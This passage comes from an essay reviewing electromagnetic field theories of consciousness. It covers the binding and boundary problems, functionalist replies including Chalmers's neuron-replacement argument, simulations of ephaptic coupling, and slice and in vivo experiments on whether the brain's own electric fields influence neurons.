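McFadden's further claim that a field makes information available everywhere within it overstates what each point contains. The electric field at a point consists of three numbers, one for each direction in space. Each number is the sum of contributions from many sources, so many combinations of sources produce the same three numbers. Most of the information is therefore in the pattern across many points, which is spread through the brain just as the neurons are. This leaves the binding problem unsolved, because we still need to explain why the values at different points belong to one experience.

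A field theorist can answer that the points, unlike the neurons, are parts of one object. This answer depends on whether fields are basic constituents of the world. Percy and colleagues acknowledge that fields may instead be a convenient way of describing something else, as ocean waves describe moving water. They considered only theories that treat fields as basic, or that can reasonably be read that way, partly because basic fields explain unity better.

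The field could be a single object without having a single experience. In a crowded room, every voice contributes to one continuous pattern of air pressure, but that doesn't make the room a single listener. The brain's field also remains continuous during dreamless sleep, when a person is usually thought to have no experience.

The effects of cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, are also hard to explain with a field theory. After this surgery, some people can't compare an object on their left with one on their right, although both halves are still in the same continuous field. A field theorist could say that without those fibres the two halves no longer fire together closely enough to share a conscious field. But then the wiring determines what becomes unified, and the continuity of the field explains much less.

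McFadden's theory, as Percy and colleagues summarise it, also attributes unity to the field having no extent in space or time relative to its own frame of reference. This seems to rely on the idea that distance and time shrink to nothing at the speed of light. However, in relativity, light has no frame of reference of its own, and the slowly changing field around a neuron isn't a beam of light. If the explanation worked, it would apply equally well to the light from a lamp.

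### Where does one field end?

The brain's field weakens with distance but has no edge, so it overlaps with the fields of other brains and of nearby electrical equipment. If a continuous field were enough for a single experience, two people in the same room would share one.

In McFadden's theory, the boundary includes the neural networks whose fields are strong and synchronized enough to stand out from the background noise. Percy and colleagues identify three problems with boundaries of this kind. A system could become conscious or unconscious because its surroundings changed, even if nothing in the system did. Noise varies from moment to moment, so parts of the brain could flicker in and out of the experience. A fixed threshold would avoid some of this, but someone would have to explain why that level matters.

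An MRI scanner illustrates the first problem, because people remain conscious inside it even though its magnetic field is more than a trillion times as strong as the brain's. McFadden could reply that a steady magnetic field has little effect on when neurons fire and so doesn't count as noise. But then the boundary depends on what affects the neurons, not on where the field is continuous.

Hunt and Jones instead set the boundary of a conscious entity by the slowest rhythm its parts share, so the boundary keeps shifting. An electricity grid is an awkward case for this rule. Its generators turn in step at 50 or 60 cycles a second, sometimes across a whole continent, so the grid could be one conscious entity. Hunt and Jones could accept this and add that the grid's experience would be extremely simple, because the shared rhythm carries so little information.

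Percy and colleagues prefer a boundary based on topology, the branch of mathematics that studies properties unaffected by stretching or bending. A rubber ring keeps its hole when stretched, and it can't have half a hole. Similarly, a field either has a vortex or closed region, or it doesn't, so such a feature could mark a sharp boundary without an arbitrary threshold.

This proposal still needs experimental support. A strong enough outside field could create or remove such features, so a system's surroundings might affect whether it was conscious. The proposal would also make conscious machines harder to build. Percy and colleagues think present-day analogue, neuromorphic and quantum computers wouldn't typically have the right topology.

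Field theorists can point out that computational theories need boundaries too. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* describes a puzzle in which someone mentally divides every wire in a computer into a top half and a bottom half. Each half carries the same signals, so the computer seems to perform the same computation twice, and the puzzle is whether it then has two minds. This weakens the boundary objection as a reason to prefer computational theories, but field theorists still have to explain where to draw their own boundary.

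### Fields in ordinary devices

If fields can be conscious, it isn't obvious why a toaster's field isn't. Hales and Ericson emphasise that cars, computers and piles of dirt are electromagnetic objects, as brains are. They distinguish the brain from other organs by the specialised complexity of its field. Hunt and Jones accept that ordinary objects have some rudimentary experience, so for them the important question is which objects have more.

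McFadden sets stricter conditions. According to Percy and colleagues, his theory requires a field that encodes complex information, which excludes the strong but simple rhythm of an epileptic seizure. He also requires the field to be strong enough to influence neural activity, about 2–4 V/m. That figure reflects the sensitivity of neurons, so it has no special importance in a machine. Percy and colleagues suggest checking instead whether the field affects at least one component that helps determine the machine's output.

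That condition is too easy to meet, because every transistor uses a field to switch. Requiring the field to link separate components would exclude a single transistor's field but not Wi-Fi, whose radio field carries complex information between devices and changes what they do.

The best reply is that Wi-Fi keeps messages separate, whereas the brain's field is supposed to combine them and feed the result back to the neurons. This distinction is reasonable, but it concerns causal organisation, so a functionalist can ask why a system with the same organisation would need a field at all.

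### What a working device would have to show

If the claim that only living tissue will do means that no other system can process information with fields, it is already false. As McFadden notes, researchers have experimented with optical computers, which process information with light. A stronger claim is that only living tissue can produce the kind of field that matters in the brain. To refute it, engineers would have to build a device without living cells and do four things:

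- State in advance which properties of the field matter, such as its shape, strength or frequency, and show that the device's field matches the brain's in those respects.
- Show that the field combines signals from many separate components and affects what they do next.
- Cancel the field without altering the signals in the wires directly, and show that the device's processing changes.
- Apply the missing field from outside and show that the original processing returns.

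The third test would be easier to interpret in a device than in a brain. Susan Pockett, another field theorist, proposed using electrodes to cancel the local field in the cortex without disrupting the neurons' firing. But the person's answers couldn't change if the firing didn't, as with the similar experiment described earlier. Engineers could design a device so that its field affected its output, then run it repeatedly on the same input with and without the field.

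A device that passed these tests would show that the relevant field doesn't require living tissue, but not that the device was conscious. McFadden thinks that creating an artificial consciousness would be the only definitive proof of a theory, but he suggests that only a conscious AI could say whether it had experiences. An AI's report would be weak evidence if the AI had learned from human descriptions of experience.

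Intelligence wouldn't settle the question either. McFadden believes that general intelligence requires consciousness, and he expects a hybrid computer to grasp problems as wholes, such as how to free a rope from a bicycle wheel. If a digital computer solved the same problems, that would count against that claim, but it wouldn't show whether either machine had experiences.

It would be more informative if a machine that had never encountered descriptions of experience began to describe its own, and then stopped when engineers cancelled its field, while its other abilities remained. This would be evidence that the descriptions depended on the field. Seth could accept that result and still doubt that the machine was conscious, because he favours the view that consciousness requires life.

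## The case that the field can be simulated or left out

Functionalists would question whether a conscious machine needs the brain's electric field. They hold that mental states depend on a system's causal organisation, whatever the system is made of. On this view, a model of the brain can leave the field out if it does nothing that matters to the mind. If the field matters because of its effects on neurons, a program can calculate those effects and apply them to model neurons.

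Brain models normally leave the field out. The usual justification, according to *ELFENN*, is that its influence is weak. But a weak influence can matter if many cells share it. Suppose the membrane voltages of 10,000 cells each fluctuate randomly by about 2 mV, and a field adds 0.1 mV to all of them. In a single cell, the fluctuations hide the field's effect. In the average of all 10,000, the fluctuations mostly cancel, leaving only about 0.02 mV of noise, a fifth of what the field adds.

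To leave the field out, a functionalist therefore has to show that its shared effect on neurons doesn't change what the brain does, or that the changes have nothing to do with the mind. It is safer to argue that the field's effects can be calculated, because that argument doesn't depend on how strong they are.

### Two neurons and a coupling term

Suppose neurons A and B lie side by side. A simple model divides each into a soma and a dendrite, with a resistance R between them inside the cell. Without a field, the membrane voltage V<sub>s</sub> of B's soma follows

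C dV<sub>s</sub>/dt = −I<sub>ion</sub> + (V<sub>d</sub> − V<sub>s</sub>)/R

where C is the membrane's capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), I<sub>ion</sub> is the current leaving through ion channels, and V<sub>d</sub> is the membrane voltage of the dendrite. The last term is the current that reaches the soma from the dendrite.

When A is active, its currents change the voltage in the fluid around B. Call this voltage φ<sub>s</sub> outside B's soma and φ<sub>d</sub> outside its dendrite. The current inside B depends on the voltages inside it, and each of those is the membrane voltage plus the voltage outside. The equation therefore gains a term:

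C dV<sub>s</sub>/dt = −I<sub>ion</sub> + (V<sub>d</sub> − V<sub>s</sub>)/R + (φ<sub>d</sub> − φ<sub>s</sub>)/R

Modellers call the new term the ephaptic current. It is zero if the outside voltage is the same at both ends of the cell. The equation for B's dendrite has the same term with the opposite sign, and A's equations have matching terms that depend on B's currents.

Suppose that during a spike one nanoampere enters A at its soma and leaves at its dendrite, 200 μm away, and that B lies parallel to A, 50 μm away. With a conductivity of 0.3 siemens per metre, the point-source formula gives about −4 microvolts outside B's soma and +4 microvolts outside its dendrite. The ephaptic current moves B's soma towards its threshold, but by 4 microvolts at most. A resting neuron's membrane potential typically has to rise by 10 millivolts or more for it to fire, so one neighbour has almost no effect.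 The same equation applies to thousands of neighbours, because their contributions to φ add.

### From two neurons to a network

The ELFENN program adds this term to every compartment of every model neuron. The currents determine the voltages outside the cells, and those voltages also alter the currents, so ELFENN solves for both at once and shortens its time step until they agree closely enough.

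Its developers, Shifman and Lewis, demonstrated it on two realistically shaped model neurons with somas 140 μm apart. A spike in one changed the other's membrane voltage by about 500 microvolts. However, they set the conductivity of the fluid at 0.01 siemens per metre, a thirtieth of the value used above. The voltage outside a cell is inversely proportional to conductivity, so in ordinary tissue the effect would be closer to 17 microvolts.

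In a second demonstration, they simulated a bundle of seven axons that fired at slightly different rates. With feedback from the field, pairs of axons tended to fire together or about half a cycle apart. This pattern was clearest at a conductivity of 0.0005, a hundredth of the lowest estimate they cite for the brain and spinal cord. They chose this extreme value to find an upper limit on the effect, so the demonstration doesn't show that coupling is this strong in a brain.

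Including the field takes much more computation, because every compartment then affects every other, rather than only its neighbours in the same cell. The work grows as n², where n is the number of compartments, instead of in proportion to n. On a computer with 8 gigabytes of memory, ELFENN may fail at 2,000–3,000 compartments, which is enough for only a handful of detailed neurons. But this limit isn't fundamental. Physicists who simulate the gravity of many stars face the same problem and reduce the work by treating distant groups of stars as single sources.

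A simpler model gives up detail for speed. Cunha, Corso and colleagues (2022), in *Ephaptic entrainment in hybrid neuronal model*, describe each neuron with one equation:

dV/dt = aV² + bV − cI<sub>ephap</sub> + I<sub>0</sub>

Here a and b describe the membrane, I<sub>0</sub> is the other input, and c sets how strongly the ephaptic input I<sub>ephap</sub> affects the cell. The local field potential supplies I<sub>ephap</sub>, so the model doesn't have to calculate the field from every compartment. The model's spikes synchronize with the field only when the ephaptic term is on.

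The same group applied this model to a network in *Can ephapticity contribute to brain complexity?* (2024). Hunt and MacIver, who favour a field theory of consciousness, report that coupling raised the network's complexity by 7–13% and cite this as evidence that fields matter in the brain. If the result holds for real brains, it counts against leaving the field out. But it came from a program that represents the field only as a term in an equation, so it also supports the view that software can capture the field's effects.

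Field theorists can accept that a computer can simulate a field's behaviour and information processing, at least approximately. Percy and colleagues accept this, but they deny that simulation would be enough for consciousness, because the theories they examine require the physical field itself.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

The best-known argument that the physical field isn't needed is a version of the thought experiment in which silicon parts gradually replace a person's neurons. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) uses it to defend what he calls organizational invariance, the principle that if one system is conscious, any system with the same functional organisation at a fine enough grain has the same experiences. The functional organisation consists of a set of components, the possible states of each, and the rules by which those states depend on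 earlier states and on inputs.

In his version, each replacement is a chip, and small converters turn electrical and chemical signals into digital ones and back. When two neighbouring neurons are both chips, he removes the converters between them and connects the chips directly. By the end no neurons are left, but the organisation is the same.

He adds that if glial cells (the brain's supporting cells) play a part, the procedure replaces them too. A functionalist can treat the field similarly. Each replacement chip would measure the voltage along the space the neuron used to occupy, calculate how the neuron would have responded, and pass currents into the fluid so that the remaining neurons received their usual field. Two chips could send each other the value of the ephaptic term as a digital signal.

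If the final system has no experience, the person's experience must have disappeared during the replacement. It could have stopped suddenly when one chip replaced one neuron. Chalmers finds this implausible because it would require a jump in the laws of nature at an arbitrary point. Or it could have faded. He imagines a half-replaced man, Joe, at a basketball game. Joe says the players' uniforms are bright red, but he experiences only a faint pink. He reasons perfectly well but is wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this implausible too, and concludes that the experience never faded.

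He then imagines a switch between a small part of the brain and a chip with the same function. If the material mattered, flipping the switch might turn a person's experience of an apple from red to blue and back, but the person wouldn't notice, because everything involved in noticing would work as before. The switch could also alternate between a real field and a calculated one. A field theorist who thinks the difference matters has to accept that someone paying full attention could fail to notice a dramatic change in their own experience.

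### Ways to resist the argument

Some field theorists can defend a sudden disappearance of consciousness. If consciousness depends on the topology of the field, as Percy and colleagues suggest, a gradual change in the field could destroy a vortex or closed region at a definite moment, so the cut-off wouldn't be arbitrary. But the person would go on describing vivid experiences after the experiences had stopped, and the theory would have to explain why those descriptions were no longer reliable.

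Another way to resist the argument is to deny that Joe is working properly. *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025) reports Ned Block's objection that Joe's introspection is malfunctioning, because he can no longer tell by introspection what he experiences. Chalmers says that Joe can't be malfunctioning because his organisation is normal. But that assumes organisation determines whether introspection works, which someone who thinks the material matters would deny.

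Mogensen's own reply relies on vagueness. Just as there is no exact number of grains at which sand becomes a heap, there may be no exact number of chips at which a brain stops being a brain. Suppose an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it counts as brain activity. It is then indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience, and he definitely has no other, so he doesn't have a faint one.

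This reply assumes that consciousness has vague boundaries and that conscious brain activity is holistic in this way, and both assumptions are controversial. It also suits biological naturalism better than it suits most field theories, because the word "brain" is vague but the strength of a field at a given place is not. To use the reply, a field theorist would have to say that it is vague which fields are similar enough to the brain's, and those who want a sharp topological boundary can't say that.

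### Would the replacement need a real field?

A more serious objection is that the thought experiment may never end in a digital computer. A chip that replaces one neuron has to affect the living cells around it exactly as the neuron did. If those cells respond to the field, the chip has to produce a real field. It would then be closer to the inorganic tissue Hales wants to build than to an ordinary processor. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* quotes Chirimuuta's view that a perfect equivalent of a neuron "would have to be something more like a duplicate", well beyond Chalmers's electronic substitutes.

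Chalmers answers that if silicon can't do what a neuron does, his principle doesn't apply to silicon. This saves the principle but makes it less useful because, as Mogensen points out, it could be true even if copying a conscious brain's organisation required biological cells.

A functionalist can make a better argument by pointing out that once chips have replaced a whole region, only the living cells outside it still need its field. The voltage in the fluid outside a closed surface depends only on the currents that cross the surface and on any sources outside it. A shell of electrodes around the region could therefore supply the right field to the remaining cells, while the chips inside exchanged only digital signals. The shell would expand as chips replaced more neurons, and engineers could remove it once no living cells were left. This is far beyond current technology, but in principle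 it would let engineers turn a brain into a digital system without changing its behaviour.

Benitez, Pennartz and Senn (2023) imagine a more practical route in *The conductor model of consciousness, our neuromorphic twins, and the human-AI deal*. Doctors implant neuromorphic chips in many patients to restore lost functions. The chips learn from the surrounding brain and gradually take over functions connected with experience. Engineers then combine chips trained in different people into a complete artificial brain. If every part could contribute to a patient's experience, Benitez and colleagues see no reason why the whole couldn't be conscious.

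A field theorist could object that each chip worked in a brain whose living tissue still produced a field, so success in each patient wouldn't show that all the chips together could work without one. The proposal also relies on brain-like hardware, and Benitez and colleagues accept that conventional computer architecture is arguably inadequate.

Parra thinks a slow copy of a neuron doesn't do the same job as the original, just as a self-driving car that takes seconds to recognise a pedestrian doesn't do the same job as one that takes milliseconds. A functionalist should agree when the copy is a chip that has to keep up with living cells. A complete simulation with a simulated body is different because all its parts can slow down together. Chalmers would run the switch experiment on a slowed-down system, and he thinks it would be arbitrary if speed alone changed experience.

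Parra also worries that a detailed simulation would take far too long to run, partly because some fields travel at the speed of light. This is probably too pessimistic for the electric fields in ephaptic coupling, which cross a brain in a tiny fraction of the time a spike takes. ELFENN therefore treats them as following the currents without delay. The worry would be more serious if experience depended on quantum processes, which this approximation leaves out.

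### How much detail matters

Whether a simulated field is good enough depends on which details count as part of the system's organisation. Chalmers includes enough detail to determine everything the system is able and disposed to do. If the field affects behaviour only by changing membrane voltages, the organisation has to include how much one neuron's current changes another's voltage. It doesn't have to include what carries that influence, which could be fluid or a number in a computer's memory.

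A simulation can't be required to match living neurons to the microsecond. With ephaptic coupling switched off, ELFENN and the standard simulator NEURON solved the same equations, but their spike times differed by 10–20 microseconds. A real neuron is noisy and wouldn't repeat its own spikes that precisely either. A functionalist can therefore accept small errors, as long as they don't change what the system tends to do.

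But behaviour may be the wrong guide to how much detail experience requires. Chalmers replies that molecules in the brain constantly move and change without altering its function. If such details mattered, people's experiences might be changing all the time without their noticing. This is a good argument against tying experience to individual molecules, but it is less effective against field theories, because a field's large-scale pattern can stay the same while the molecules that produce it change.

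*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* distinguishes a simulation, which shares the mathematical structure of a model of its target, from a duplicate, which must also have the physical properties and causal processes that the model describes. Whether a device duplicates a neuron therefore depends on the model. If the model includes the voltage outside the cell as a physical property, a duplicate must have a real voltage there, which a digital program lacks. Functionalists deny that experience requires a duplicate in this sense.

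Functionalists can still care about hardware. Shiller, in *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, defines enbrainment as the degree to which dedicated pieces of hardware carry out the main parts of an algorithm. A processor that updates every model neuron in turn has little enbrainment, while a chip with a separate circuit for each neuron has much more. Shiller suggests that this could matter on some versions of functionalism, partly because of the objection that almost any physical object can count as running almost any program under a suitable description. Requiring each part of the program to have its own hardware would rule out many of those descriptions. It would also give functionalists a reason to doubt that an ordinary computer running ELFENN could be conscious, even if consciousness requires neither life nor a real neural field.

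### Living cells as hardware

For a functionalist, being alive doesn't give the neurons in a biohybrid system a special claim to experience. If engineers replaced the culture in DishBrain with chips that responded to every pulse in the same way, including any effects of the field, the chips would have whatever experiences the culture had, if any. The electronics could also be part of what has the experience, because the closed loop runs through the decoder and the game, and the relevant organisation might extend beyond the culture.

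Living cells could still be the best hardware, because simulating a culture would require measuring its connections and the properties of its cells, whereas the culture works without anyone knowing them. A functionalist can also accept Chirimuuta's conclusion that brain-like performance probably needs living neurons, because that conclusion is about what engineers can build in practice.

Functionalism also doesn't imply that neuron cultures lack experience. Human neurons form some of their connections on their own, and they might form the organisation that experience requires. A functionalist could then treat human neurons in a device as evidence that it might be conscious. They would have equally strong reason to think a silicon device was conscious if they knew it had the same organisation.

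## Evidence that the brain's fields influence its neurons

If the brain's field had no effect on neurons, a simulation could safely leave it out, and field theorists couldn't explain how people report what they are conscious of. There is good evidence that fields as weak as the brain's own can change the timing of neurons' firing. There is much less evidence that they do so while an animal behaves normally, and very little that cognition or consciousness depends on them.

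The field's effect is hard to isolate because neurons that share a field are usually linked by synapses too. If two cells fire together, a connection between them or a common input could be the cause. The best experiments therefore block or cut the connections or control the field directly, unlike recordings from a working brain.

### Twelve electrodes around a neuron

Anastassiou and colleagues blocked the synapses with drugs in slices of cortex from young rats, then applied an electric field to individual pyramidal cells. One fine glass electrode measured the voltage inside the cell body, and several measured the voltage just outside it. Another, usually 50–150 μm away, passed a weak alternating current that produced voltages like those of a local field potential. Earlier experiments had measured the outside voltage at a single point at least 50 μm from the cell, which made it hard to work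 out what happened at the membrane.

A current of 100 nanoamperes produced a field of about 3 mV/mm near the cell. The field changed the membrane voltage by about 0.16 mV when it alternated once a second and by 0.14 mV when it alternated 100 times a second. The firing threshold was about 25 mV above the resting level, so the field couldn't make a resting cell fire.

The team then injected a steady current that made each cell fire two to four times a second. Adding the field didn't significantly change the number of spikes, but it did change their timing. One measure of this uses each spike's phase φ, which is its position in the field's cycle. For N spikes,

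R = |(1/N) Σ e<sup>iφ</sup>|

R is 0 if the spikes are spread evenly over the cycle and 1 if they all come at the same point. With a field that alternated once a second, R was 0.046 at 0.74 mV/mm and 0.145 at 5.9 mV/mm. If the likelihood of a spike varies over the cycle like a cosine wave, spikes were about 1.2 times as likely at the favoured point as at the opposite one in the weaker field, and about 1.8 times as likely in the stronger field.

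Slowly oscillating fields were the most effective. At one cycle a second, even the weakest field had a significant effect. The effect was still clear at 8 cycles a second, but at 30 cycles a second the field had to reach about 5.6 mV/mm to have a significant effect.

Anastassiou and colleagues explain neurons' sensitivity to slow fields with an example calculation. A neuron that takes 100 milliseconds to rise 10 mV to its threshold gains 0.1 mV per millisecond, so an extra 0.5 mV makes it spike 5 milliseconds earlier. They are less sure why faster fields have less effect, but suggest that the currents involved in spiking and differences between parts of the neuron may both contribute.

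The researchers also recorded from four neurons at once, all within 100 μm of one another. As the field grew stronger, the four cells increasingly fired at the same point in its cycle, even though their synapses were blocked. A shared field can therefore coordinate the firing of neurons without synaptic communication.

However, the field in these experiments came from an electrode, and blocking the synapses left the membranes with unusually little electrical noise. Such cells have about 0.2–0.4 mV of noise, and synaptic activity in a living brain adds much more. A sceptic can therefore doubt that the effect survives in a working brain. Anastassiou and colleagues reply that their fields were about as strong as natural ones. Small effects can also show up in the average of many cells, as in the earlier example of 10,000 neurons.

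### Cancelling the field and cutting the tissue

*Slow periodic activity in the longitudinal hippocampal slice can self-propagate non-synaptically* (Chiang et al., 2019) studied a field that the tissue made itself. Slices of mouse hippocampus produced slow waves of activity, similar to those in deep sleep, that travelled at about 0.1 metres per second. The waves travelled at the same speed with or without working chemical synapses and gap junctions.

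In *Neural WiFi*, Durand describes how his laboratory then cancelled the field. Sensors measured it inside the tissue, and a circuit applied an opposite field to hold the total at zero. The wave stopped exactly where the circuit was operating. Applied fields of 1–5 mV/mm, about as strong as the tissue's own, could also control the wave's speed.

This is the most direct evidence that a field made by neural tissue affects other neurons, because removing the field removed the effect. The strength of the evidence depends on how accurately the circuit cancelled the field, since an opposing field that was too strong could have inhibited the cells by itself.

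The laboratory also cut the slices all the way through. Waves still crossed the cut, as long as the gap was no wider than 400 μm.

Activity crossing a cut doesn't by itself prove that a field is responsible, because chemicals can diffuse through the fluid. In an earlier study, *Propagation of non-synaptic epileptiform activity across a lesion in rat hippocampal slices* (2001), Lian, Bikson, Durand and colleagues found that epileptic activity stayed synchronized across a complete cut. They concluded that diffusion, most probably of potassium, was enough to explain it.

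The speed of the slow waves is the best reason to think that potassium didn't carry them. *Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex* (Rebollo, Telenczuk and colleagues, 2021) cites speeds of 0.05–8 millimetres per second for potassium. At those speeds, potassium would take at least 50 milliseconds to cross 400 μm. A wave moving at 100 millimetres per second covers the same distance in 4 milliseconds.

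Other experiments found similar speeds. In *Subthreshold Oscillating Waves in Neural Tissue Propagate by Volume Conduction*, a laser triggered waves of 5 to 50 cycles a second in six hippocampal slices, and the waves crossed a cut at 0.10–0.13 metres per second. An electric field crosses a slice almost instantly, so the delay must come from how the cells respond. *Epileptic activity propagation by electric field coupling*, a conference abstract, reports that 54% of the brief epileptic discharges between seizures crossed a cut in the hippocampus, at an average of 0.087 metres per second. An insulating layer in the cut blocked the activity, but it would stop potassium as well as electric current.

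In the slice experiments of Anastassiou and colleagues, fields only shifted the timing of spikes. Durand's claim that natural fields can excite neighbouring neurons is compatible with this if the cells just ahead of the wave are already close to threshold. *Realistic modeling of mesoscopic ephaptic coupling in the human brain* (Ruffini, Salvador and colleagues, 2020) estimates that each mV/mm of field changes membrane voltage by about 0.1–0.2 mV. Even at 5 mV/mm, that is no more than 1 mV, far less than a resting neuron needs to fire. Some of the Durand laboratory's experiments also removed calcium from the fluid to block synapses, and low calcium makes neurons easier to excite.

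Durand says that other scientists and reviewers were incredulous, and that he tried to disprove the idea without success. Field theorists have been more enthusiastic. Hunt and Jones call his team's work the strongest evidence for ephaptic coupling, and Hunt and MacIver describe the 2019 study as unambiguous proof that ephaptic coupling alone can transmit meaningful information. The experiments show that activity on one side of a cut can start activity on the other, but not that the wave carries anything more than its timing, or that a brain with working synapses relies on it. Durand says the function of these waves is "still a mystery".

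### Turning half of a slice upside down

A neuron responds mainly to the part of a field that runs along its length. Ruffini and colleagues use an approximation for the change in membrane voltage at the end of a long, straight cell:

δV = λE cos θ

Here E is the strength of the field, θ is the angle between the field and the cell, and λ is a length that depends on the cell's electrical properties. The figures above correspond to a λ of 0.1–0.2 mm. Turning the cell around reverses the field's effect, and a field at right angles to the cell has none. Two pieces of cortex should therefore influence each other in the normal way only if their cells point in the same direction.

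Rebollo and colleagues tested this on slices of ferret visual cortex. They cut each slice through all its layers and usually left the two halves touching. Each half kept its own slow rhythm, with its cells firing together and then falling silent about once every four seconds on average. They used tiny puffs of glutamate to speed up or slow down one half's rhythm and checked whether the other half followed.

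Ten of the 16 slices responded. In one example, the second half started at 0.43 cycles a second. It sped up to 0.77 when the first half ran at 0.66, and slowed to 0.23 when the first half ran at 0.33. Across 15 such changes, the shifts in the two halves were moderately correlated (R² = 0.42). But all 15 came from the 10 slices that responded, so the correlation exaggerates how reliable the effect is.

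The team then turned one half upside down, so that the upper layers on one side lay next to the lower layers on the other. The electric signal still crossed the cut, but the rhythm no longer did. This is the most important control in the study, because potassium would diffuse across the cut whichever way up the tissue was. But the team tested the rhythm in only three inverted slices. If inversion made no difference and each slice had a 10 in 16 chance of responding, all three would fail about 5% of the time.

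Reversing the cells should reverse the field's effect, not remove it. But the effect disappeared in Rebollo and colleagues' experiment, and also in a model they built. They suggest that connections within the tissue normally amplify the field's small push, but don't amplify a push in the opposite direction.

Two other controls show that the signal crossing the cut was electrical. It still crossed when the researchers put a piece of Teflon between the halves. It also remained when they used the poison tetrodotoxin to stop neurons on the receiving side from firing, so those cells weren't generating it. Neither control tested whether the field caused the change in rhythm. That change took about 17 seconds on average to develop, long enough for potassium to spread between touching halves, so the case against potassium depends heavily on the inverted slices.

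The field was also weak except near the cut. A response of about 530 microvolts on one side produced only 6.7 microvolts at 1.5 mm and 3.5 microvolts at 3 mm. Between those points, the field along the slice averaged about 0.002 mV/mm, hundreds of times weaker than the weakest field that Anastassiou and colleagues tested. The field along the cells, which matters more, may have been different. But if the field caused the change in rhythm, it probably acted on cells close to the cut, and synapses then spread the effect.

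### Calculating the field in a working brain

Researchers have to study brains with intact synapses to find out whether fields influence neurons during behaviour. In *Ephaptic coupling can explain variability in neural activity*, Pinotsis and Miller (2026) analysed recordings of spikes and local field potentials from the prefrontal cortex of animals doing a memory task. The animals saw a dot in one of six positions, remembered its position after it disappeared, and looked in that direction when cued (MIT News, *Electric fields help guide neural activity, even from moment to moment*).

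Pinotsis and Miller used a model to calculate the electric field near the patch of cortex from the neural activity that would have generated it. They didn't measure the field separately. A few electrodes can't determine every current in the tissue, because many arrangements of currents produce the same readings. The calculated field therefore depends on what the model assumes about the sources and the tissue.

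Pinotsis and Miller then used Granger causality, a statistical test of whether the past of one signal helps to predict another. To test for an influence of the field e on neural activity n, researchers first predict n from its own past, then add the past of e:

n(t) = a₁n(t−1) + a₂n(t−2) + … + b₁e(t−1) + b₂e(t−2) + … + error

The strength of the influence is

G = ln(error variance without e / error variance with e)

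G is zero if the field's past adds nothing to the prediction, and it rises as the prediction improves. Researchers can swap the two signals to test for influence in the other direction. Pinotsis and Miller found that the field influenced the neurons more strongly than the neurons influenced the field. The strength of the field's influence varied from trial to trial with the power of the brain's rhythms. They describe the relationship as circular, with neurons producing a field that in turn affects them.

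### Why prediction isn't influence

A signal can predict another without affecting it if both have the same cause. Suppose a distant brain area sends a random input c, with a variance of 1, to a patch of cortex. The input appears in the field one step later and in the spikes two steps later:

e(t) = c(t−1)

n(t) = c(t−2) + w(t)

where w is independent noise, also with a variance of 1. Nothing in these equations lets the field act on the neurons. Yet predicting n from its own past leaves an error variance of 2, and adding e(t−1) reduces this to 1, because e(t−1) is exactly c(t−2). G is therefore ln 2, or about 0.69, from field to neurons. In the other direction it is zero. A researcher who had only e and n would conclude that the field drives the neurons.

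Something similar could easily happen in the brain. The local field potential comes mostly from synaptic currents, and a neuron receives synaptic input before it fires, so the field would predict spikes even without ephaptic coupling. Averaging may add to the problem, because a field combines the activity of many cells and can therefore be a less noisy measure of their shared input than any one cell's activity.

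*Statistical Analysis of Single-Trial Granger Causality Spectra* reports that a version of the test designed for single-trial data correctly recovered the direction of influence between simulated signals. This shows that the method can detect an influence when there is one, but not that it can recognise a shared cause that researchers haven't recorded.

Using calculated signals adds another difficulty. *In vivo ephaptic coupling allows memory network formation*, an earlier study by Pinotsis and Miller, tested causality between neural activity predicted by one model and fields predicted by another, both within and between two brain areas. A difference between the models could affect which signal seems to lead. The link with the power of brain rhythms in the 2026 study is also less surprising because the researchers derived both the power and the field from the same recordings.

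The slice experiments give independent reasons to expect fields to influence neurons, since they used fields about as strong as those in living brains. That makes the interpretation plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the prediction comes from the field. A stronger test would be to cancel the field with Durand's method in an animal doing the memory task and see whether its spikes changed. The researchers would also have to check that the cancelling current didn't disturb the cells in some other way.

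### Where fields may matter in normal life

The evidence that fields play a role in normal function is better in a few places where conditions favour strong coupling. According to *Neuron matters*, the Mauthner cell, a large neuron in fish, provided the first clear evidence of such interactions. When a goldfish's Mauthner cell fires once, 40 to 80 nearby neurons fire almost simultaneously.

Sounds produce voltages of around a millivolt outside the cells of the medial superior olive, a part of the brainstem that detects when signals from the two ears coincide. In *Neuronal coupling by endogenous electric fields*, Goldwyn and Rinzel (2015) modelled these neurons and found that the field changed their membrane voltages by a similar amount. They call such interactions "small but not negligible". A small shift in timing could matter in a circuit that compares when sounds arrive, but the result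 is a prediction from a model.

*Coordination of spike timing among the neurons of the cerebellum* (2026) describes spikes in one Purkinje cell (the cerebellum's main output neuron) that seem to trigger spikes in its neighbour. Each such spike also resets the neighbour's regular rhythm, which helps keep the two cells synchronized. The study calls these spikes only "potentially ephaptic". The cerebellum's large-scale fields are also very weak, so coupling between neighbours there wouldn't be evidence for the brain-wide field that most field theories need.

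In the cortex, the evidence that fields influence neurons is stronger for deep sleep than for wakefulness. In deep sleep, many cells fire together, which strengthens the field, and they do so in slow rhythms, to which neurons respond most. In a model by Rebollo and colleagues, ephaptic coupling affected only about 1% of firing when cells fired out of step, as they tend to when an animal is awake. The researchers expect a larger effect in a whole brain than in a slice, because each patch of cortex in a whole brain has neighbours on every side.

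*The goo that binds us*, a 2026 paper by proponents of field theories, argues that small effects are enough. It cites models in which fields of 1–5 mV/mm shift spikes by 1–3 milliseconds, and says these shifts add up across a population. They can, but only if the field shifts the spikes of many cells in a consistent direction and later activity depends on the change in timing. Both conditions have to be tested in each circuit.

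### Are fields needed for cognition or consciousness?

The best-known attempt to test this directly found no effect. In an experiment published in 1951, Karl Lashley's team put strips and pins of gold into the visual cortex of monkeys. Gold conducts electricity much better than brain tissue, so it should have disturbed the flow of current. As Hunt and MacIver recount, the monkeys' vision seemed unaffected, and Lashley's team concluded that the electric currents proposed by field theory were not important for integrating brain activity.

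Hunt and MacIver answer that the brain's slowly changing fields extend throughout the tissue, so the gold couldn't have removed them. The objection is fair, because a few pieces of metal would alter the field mainly around themselves. The experiment is evidence against theories in which vision depends on a precise field pattern across the visual cortex, but it doesn't rule out a weaker or more local role for the fields.

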